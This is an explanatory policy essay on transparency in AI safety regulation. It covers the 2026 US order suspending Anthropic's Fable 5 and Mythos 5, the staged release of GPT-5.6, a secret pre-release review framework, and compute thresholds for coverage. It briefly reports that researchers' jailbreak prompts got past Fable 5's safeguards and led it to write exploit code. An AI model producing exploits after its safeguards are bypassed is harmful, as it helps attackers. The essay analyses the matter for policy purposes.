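# Transparency requirements for AI regulation: public criteria, published lists of covered models, and how outsiders can verify that a rulebook is fair

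## What a safety regime must show to outsiders

In AI policy, a safety regime is the set of rules, offices and procedures a government uses to review, restrict or approve AI models for safety or security reasons. Its rulebook sets out which models the regime covers, what their developers must do and how officials make decisions. Transparency requirements oblige the government to publish some of this information so that outsiders can check whether officials followed the rules and treated developers alike.

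Two American cases from June 2026 show the problem that transparency requirements address. On 12 June the AI company Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. But the government did not publish the order,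 the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out.

Lawyers had to infer which legal authority the Commerce Department had used. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Commerce had most likely relied on its export control regulations. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found problems with that theory and then considered other authorities, including sanctions law. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reposted.

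By then the White House had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, to limit GPT-5.6, which it had not yet launched, to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that models of that calibre were handled this way. OpenAI confirmed that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request. Outsiders had little more than the source's remark from which to work out which models the government would restrict.

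### Transparency of developers and transparency of the regime

In AI policy, "transparency" usually means that companies disclose information about their models, such as test results, safeguards and incidents. Transparency of the regime means that the regulator discloses information about its own rules and decisions. People often confuse the two, and a lot of one can hide a lack of the other.

The June order is an example. Anthropic publicly described thousands of hours of adversarial testing of Fable 5 with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and conceded that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. Readers still could not tell from this which rule the Commerce Department had applied. More disclosure by companies would not have helped, because the government held the missing information.

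Companies can also disclose information to a regulator without it reaching the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models. The agency learned more about the models, but the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests, so outsiders learned nothing about the agency.

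### Coverage, thresholds and review

A coverage criterion determines which models are covered, meaning subject to the regime's duties or restrictions. It often includes a threshold, a value that some measured quantity must pass. That quantity is commonly training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and several American proposals have used 10²⁶, ten times as much. Other criteria are based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases coverage on a classified measurement of hacking ability.

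Some regimes also use designation, in which officials decide that a particular model or company is covered. A developer can calculate for itself whether its model exceeds a public compute threshold, but if designation is based on classified tests, it has to wait for officials to tell it whether it is covered.

Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the developer releases it more widely. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A review after release therefore comes too late to do much, and a preview for a few approved partners delays the public release of the weights that makes the model open.

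### What a regime can publish

A regime that wanted to open itself to inspection would have eight kinds of material to choose from:

1. The coverage criteria, including any thresholds.
2. The procedure and its time limits: who tests the model, when the clock starts and what happens when it runs out.
3. The list of covered models, which the EU's AI Act provides for.
4. The application route, by which a developer asks whether its model is covered, requests a review or seeks early access to someone else's model.
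5. The reasons for each decision, including the legal authority behind it.
6. The test methods.
7. The test results.
8. The names of the organisations that get early access, which American officials call trusted partners.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) makes demands that a government could be held to. She wants a maximum review period, with release as the default when it expires. She also wants every review to end with a written rationale for one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. She counted roughly 100 organisations approved for early access in August 2026 and found no published criteria for joining them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a programme that companies badly want to enter and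 that outsiders do not understand.

Publishing both the coverage criteria and the list of covered models is more useful than publishing either alone. The criteria help developers plan but don't show whether officials follow them, and the list shows which models are covered but not why. With both, outsiders can check officials' decisions by looking for models that meet the criteria but are missing from the list. Where a criterion calls for judgement, such as "advanced cyber capabilities", outsiders also need the officials' reasons, since two honest officials could interpret it differently.

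### What "fair" means

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure shows something that rules need if people are to live by them. The table applies these eight requirements to AI regulation.

| Requirement | Question for a safety regime | Disclosure that helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
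| General | Do officials apply rules for all developers, or issue orders aimed at one? | Criteria, list of covered models |
| Published | Can a developer read the rule before officials apply it? | Criteria, procedure |
| Prospective | Did the rule exist before the release that it restricts? | Dated criteria |
| Clear | Can a developer work out whether the rule covers its model? | Criteria, test methods |
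| Consistent | Can a developer obey one demand without breaking another? | Criteria, procedure |
| Practicable | Can a developer do what the rule demands? | Procedure, reasons |
| Stable | Do the criteria last long enough to plan around? | Dated versions of the criteria |
| Applied as written | Do the decisions match the rule? | List, reasons, results |

The June order did badly on practicability because Anthropic could shut out foreign nationals only by shutting out everybody. Generality is harder to judge, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the rulebook. Both June cases could follow from one rule, that the government holds back models with strong hacking abilities. A more skeptical observer would notice that Anthropic got a compulsory order after release while OpenAI got a request before release, and that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *AI+ Government*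 newsletter took roughly the skeptical view and wrote of "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

AI rules are hard to keep stable, because a threshold that covers only frontier models this year may cover ordinary models next year. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), presumes that the American benchmarks will change for this reason. Publishing dated versions of the rules, with some notice of each change, would probably satisfy most of what Fuller wanted.

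Philosophers have disputed how much follows from Fuller's list. Fuller held that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that officials keep secret, and he concluded that a system of secret rules is not really law. The lecture notes in Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) reject the inference because a state can have laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey. They add that a villain directing evil henchmen would need to follow Fuller's advice too. Fuller's opponent H. L. A. Hart similarly objected that the eight principles describe efficient rule-making, and that poisoners have principles of efficiency as well. These objections count against Fuller's theory of what law is, but much less against using his list as a checklist. Even the Pomona notes say that the rule of law depends on the eight conditions.

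Secret rules can still work as rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) observes that laws guide both what citizens do and how officials respond. A secret law cannot guide citizens, but it may still guide officials well. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may have applied it scrupulously ever since. Secrecy does not show that a regime is unfair, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether it is.

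Officials could also meet all eight of Fuller's requirements without ever letting a developer speak. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron adds a second list, which includes a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a right to present evidence, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. Waldron thinks this list is closer to what ordinary people want when they call for the rule of law. The American order of June 2026 offers few of these protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that officials will share assessment results with developers only "as appropriate", and that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation.

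A safety regime must also show that developers have equal access to the process. *Rule of Law*, a basic account from Cambridge University Press, grounds the ideal in equality, both between officials and everyone else and among the people whom the rules bind. A regime can breach the second kind of equality without writing a biased rule if it shows the rulebook to some developers and not to others. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the American rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

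Together, these give a working definition of fairness. A safety regime is fair if it decides by rules that meet Fuller's eight requirements, if every developer can read those rules and enter the process on the same terms, and if a developer it rules against is told why and can contest the decision before someone other than the official who made it.

Fuller doubted whether courtroom methods suit every task of government, and his main example was the allocation of scarce resources. Deciding who gets early access to a model looks like a similar task. A full hearing for every rejected applicant would be excessive, but that is no reason to withhold the eligibility criteria.

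A regime can be fair in this sense and still review the wrong models. Suppose a government publishes a rule requiring a thirty-day review of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One developer trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and waits thirty days to release it. Another stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, improves its model's hacking skills with some inexpensive further training, and releases it the same day. The government has applied its rule exactly as written, but the more dangerous model was never reviewed.

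Conversely, a decision may be sound even though no outsider can check it against a rule. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If he is right, the June order may have been such a decision. Whether officials followed a rule and whether the rule is good are therefore separate questions. Publishing the rule doesn't settle either one, but it lets outsiders investigate both. Fuller also believed that officials who must explain themselves will generally make better decisions. That seems plausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his link between legality and justice tentative and controversial.

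### Who the outsiders are

Rival developers need to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the finished model will face review. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that they may be unable to do so if the criteria are classified. They also need to see enough of the list of covered models, and of the reasons behind it, to check whether a competitor's comparable model was treated the same way.

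De Mooy notes that the universities, hospitals and banks that build on frontier models found out in June that a government decision could remove a critical supplier overnight. These customers care less about thresholds, but they need to know what can trigger a suspension and what would end it.

Researchers need the test methods and results in enough detail to repeat or criticise the work. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. For the general public, she asks only for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, along with prompt notice whenever a review ends in a restriction.

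Legislators have to decide whether to keep the regime in its present form. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep reviews voluntary or require them by law, and it warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Congress would struggle to assess that risk without knowing which developers took part. Courts need a stated legal authority and a record of reasons, because a judge cannot easily review a decision without knowing its basis. Unlike a hospital or a three-person start-up, legislators and courts can, in principle, read classified papers.

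Other governments are also outsiders. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. It was still unclear in October whether the unpublished framework rules out such sharing, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*. British officials would want to know whether the delay comes from a rule for all foreign partners or a decision about Britain.

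## The American pre-release review of 2026 and its unpublished rules

The rulebook that British officials would want to read came from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order itself was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is three pages long, and much of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, about a page long, sets up the review of new AI models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

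### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Commerce Department.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. The clause does not specify who decides whether a particular model has passed it, though the NSA director seems the most likely candidate. The Congressional Research Service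 noted in July that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so the public knows that the test measures hacking ability but not what result makes a model covered.

Clause (b) concerns the "voluntary framework", which officials had to design with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

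The order's 30-day review period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe it as a review before public release. Nothing limits how long those partners may have the model before everybody else, so a developer could follow the order and still hold a model back from the public for months. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he worried that it would stifle innovation. The Center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing or agree with the developer on how to fix a problem, which the order doesn't address.

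Under the disclaimer in clause (c), nobody may read Section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, so officials can still use any power they have under another law, and Section 5 expressly leaves such powers intact. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose 30-day review dragged on for 60 days could not sue under the order.

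The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the "benchmarking process". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes the threshold as classified too, plausibly, since a threshold expressed as test scores would reveal something about the tests. But the order does not classify the voluntary framework, the names of the trusted partners or the legal basis of the system. It also does not require officials to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, so Trump left that choice to them.

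### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

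Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic says they all did, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

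Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing in reply. If Anthropic is right, a rule that applied to Fable 5 for this reason should also have applied to several models already on sale. Officials may have had another reason, such as being more worried about any jailbreak of a highly capable model because the next one could expose more dangerous skills.

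The Commerce Department issued the June order under export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this use of export controls the first known of its kind. The new review system played no part in the order. The Brennan Center notes that Trump had given the department only a consultative role in designing the tests, and that the department acted before the classified testing could have begun.

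Officials suggested from the start that the ban could be temporary. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations. By then, several agencies had decided that Fable 5 could return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

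Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls. It had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

The government attached conditions, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter seen by Reuters. Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises the letter: Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes another passage, in which Commerce reserves the right to reconsider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised the government early access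 to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a less formal process. An unnamed source told Axios that the request to limit GPT-5.6 had come from two parts of the White House: the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. According to another account from an unnamed source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

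Accounts differ on how those companies got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. In a staff memo cited by Quartz (2026), Altman said that the government was approving access customer by customer. Depending on which account is right, officials only knew the names, commented on them or could veto them, and a written procedure would have made clear which.

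The model stayed below the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own standards. It found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model. It also objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default.

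The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 9 July the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Rivals who read about Anthropic's case could at least learn which flaw had caused the trouble and how Anthropic had fixed it, but OpenAI's case gave them no such guidance.

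On 21 July, Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. By then, officials had dealt with all three leading labs but had not finished the rules.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. The finished version is probably a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of withheld records that includes this title.

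On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The next day, White House staff went through the text with industry. Unnamed sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

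The text may not have been final. Forlini calls it the "current draft" and reports that attendees suggested holding another event. The date in the index supports the official's account, though it doesn't rule out later changes.

Three unnamed sources told Axios on 4 August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share details only with companies in the process. Companies that were not invited had to guess at the contents. A White House official had already defended this approach, saying that even if things were unclassified, the administration would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

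That remark suggests that at least part of the framework was unclassified in August. But Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that in October officials withheld the whole document from a non-profit that had sued for it, and that one of the exemptions they cited covers classified information. Officials may have classified the text since then, or the August remark may have concerned something else. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they had still released none of it in early November.

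The White House has not explained the secrecy in detail. Forlini could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or doing something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and argued that the country could not regulate such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary. Stan reported that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wanted the text published.

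### What leaked

Almost everything outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* on the framework, which relies on people briefed on the 4 August meetings. They may have heard a summary without reading the text, so their wording may not be exact.

- Unnamed sources said that a covered frontier model is a closed model (one that is not open-weight) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
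- Unnamed sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Unnamed sources said that it excludes open models, and that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the exemption separately.
- Unnamed sources said that, during the review, officials would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log in detail who used them.
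- Unnamed sources said that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Unnamed sources said that officials had encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

The leaked definition doesn't fully match the order. The order bases coverage on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The definition's restriction to closed models does not appear in the order. The NSA's classified threshold might make the definition precise, but then only developers who know the threshold could apply it. The leaks are also compatible with officials judging each model individually.

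The exemption for open models is the most surprising item, since review before release matters most for models that the government cannot have switched off later. If the leaks are accurate, the framework covers only models that it can have switched off, as it did in June.

The exemption may not last. Advisers told companies at the meeting that the government would not test open-weight models "for now", according to two attendees cited in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia, whose chief executive campaigns for open models, had staff at the meetings, and he had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. These contacts do not show that Nvidia won the exemption, but that would be easier to rule out if the government published its reasons.

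Requesting nearly finished models lets testers examine something close to what the public will use, including its safeguards. But the developer then has only a few weeks to fix whatever they find, unless it delays the launch.

### Is the system voluntary?

The administration says developers remain free to release what they like. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the GPT-5.6 restrictions. The official added that the companies alone decided timing and scope and that any testing or meetings were voluntary, and cited the order's disclaimer about licensing.

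Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, which gives this account some support. But Smillie reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. In a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His post does not strictly contradict the White House denial, because export controls applied to Fable 5 but not to GPT-5.6. Still, a developer who read both would have trouble working out whether it needed approval.

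*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the order created an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for a licence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, spoke of an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said that the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime".

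The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at greatest length. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But it argues that once the government had forced one company to withdraw its best models, the next company had good reason to treat a request as a command. Conner, who wrote it, repeated the charge of de facto licensing in October. 高 quotes a similar view from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

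The Center also gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse the secrecy. He could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or he could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Outsiders would struggle to detect either abuse without a published list of partners or published reasons for decisions.

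Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on the company. It was nearly accurate for Anthropic in June. An export licence requirement makes a company get permission before it supplies a product to foreigners, and in Anthropic's case it led to everyone losing access to the models. Even after 30 June, Anthropic could not simply opt out of working with the government on its next release, because Lutnick's letter covered future models and in it he threatened a new licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

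The case is weaker for OpenAI. It had no known legal duty to wait, and according to the Brennan Center, a developer could apparently override officials' concerns and release its model, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. A company that openly refused a request would test the government's account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cooperated instead, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company cooperates out of agreement or fear.

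The companies accept some kinds of review. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Axios reported that by late June both companies were pressing the administration to write down a procedure.

The main episodes in this dispute took place before officials finished that procedure. They are good evidence of how the government behaved in June and July, but the framework may have changed how it behaves now. The framework might let a developer release its model after 30 days, or it might let officials extend the review until they are satisfied. The first rule would support the administration's account, and the second the critics'.

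### What outsiders can see

The table shows the status of each of the eight kinds of disclosure in the American review as of early November 2026. "Leaked" means the information came from unnamed sources or from documents that reached the press unofficially.

| Disclosure | Public | Leaked | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage criteria | Coverage depends on hacking ability | Closed models only, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold, and what the leaked terms mean |
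| Procedure and time limits | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Secure storage, access logs, several offices involved | When the clock starts and what happens when it runs out |
| List of covered models | Nothing | Nothing | The whole list |
| Application route | Developers can ask whether a model is covered | Nothing | Which office to ask and how soon it must answer |
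| Reasons for decisions | Companies' accounts and brief official remarks | Parts of Lutnick's letters to Anthropic | The legal basis of the framework and the reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 |
| Test methods | The benchmarks measure hacking ability and are classified | Nothing | The tests themselves |
| Test results | Only what developers report, such as CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards | Nothing | The government's own findings |
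| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | About 20 companies had early access to GPT-5.6 | The full list and the eligibility criteria |

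## Coverage criteria that outsiders can check

The American review bases coverage on a classified measure of hacking ability, so outsiders cannot apply its criterion even to a model they have studied closely. Other laws and bills use published numerical thresholds, but companies often don't disclose the information needed to apply them. A rival may know that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP but not how many FLOP a developer used.

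A criterion is checkable to the extent that somebody outside both the government and the company can apply it and get the regulator's answer.

### The rules as written

The first three rules in the table are laws, and the last two are bills in Congress.

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A European Commission decision using the factors in Annex XIII | Either is enough |
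| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The full duties need both |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The full duties need both |
| H.R. 8094 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or high-risk performance | Any one is enough |
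| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | The main duties need all three |

The EU's figure comes from Article 51, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties under the Act. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Outsiders can therefore use compute to determine a model's default classification, which is usually but not always final.

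H.R. 8094, introduced in March 2026, would make developers publish facts about their training data and test results. According to Legisletter's summary, *H.R. 8094* (2026), the bill's four triggers apply only to models with at least 1 billion parameters, and fully open-source models are exempt.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two tiers for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that had more than $50 million in gross revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor. A "very large" developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Licensed verification organisations would also assess it.

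How the tests combine affects what an outsider has to find out. Under H.R. 8094, one figure above its threshold proves that a model is covered, but proving that it is exempt requires all four figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, proving that a company is a large frontier developer requires its compute, revenue and spending, but evidence that it spent only $600 million would be enough to show that it is not one.

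### Training compute

The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and a cloud company that rents out the chips will know much of this too. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Large training runs take planning, so the Commission expects an estimate before the run starts.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the total should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for generating private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data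 that anyone can download.

A model's total depends partly on which rulebook is used. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but it does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a smaller total under the Act than under EU rules.

Developers can estimate total compute from their hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips actually reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% of peak speed. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, according to *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. At 30%, the same chip-hours would give about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

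The other method works from the model itself. For a standard language model, the approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six.

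Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters in total but only 200 billion active ones, an outsider who used the total would get an estimate five times too high.

### A worked example

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

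C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. The next table shows whether that conclusion holds as the estimate gets less precise. The 30% row uses the error margin the Commission allows developers. The last three rows use the 90% ranges that Epoch gives for estimates it labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative".

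| Possible error | Range (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Factor of 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | No |
| Factor of 3 | 6 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | No |
| Factor of 10 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | Unclear |
| Factor of 31 | 5.8 × 10²³ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | Unclear |

If an outsider estimates a model's training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP and could be off by a factor of two, they can't tell whether the model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but they can be confident that it is below 10²⁶. A threshold is therefore harder to check when more models are near it. Even developers can't always be sure, though their range of uncertainty is smaller. With a 30% margin of error, a model they estimate at between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be above or below the EU's threshold.

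When a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, outsiders can calculate its training compute in a minute. Epoch AI gets 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this way. When developers publish neither count, Epoch often estimates compute from test scores, using the compute that other models needed to score as well. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

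By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models that it believed were at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below but that it couldn't rule out. For two in five of these models, a careful outsider could not say with confidence whether the EU's presumption applied. Some of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch included them because of how well they perform and how many chips their developers own.

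The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also has borderline cases. Epoch estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold.

### Compute after pre-training

The formula 6ND works best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything between pre-training and release. For years outsiders could ignore post-training, because developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pre-training. In the worked example, post-training on that scale would add 1% to the total and not change the result.

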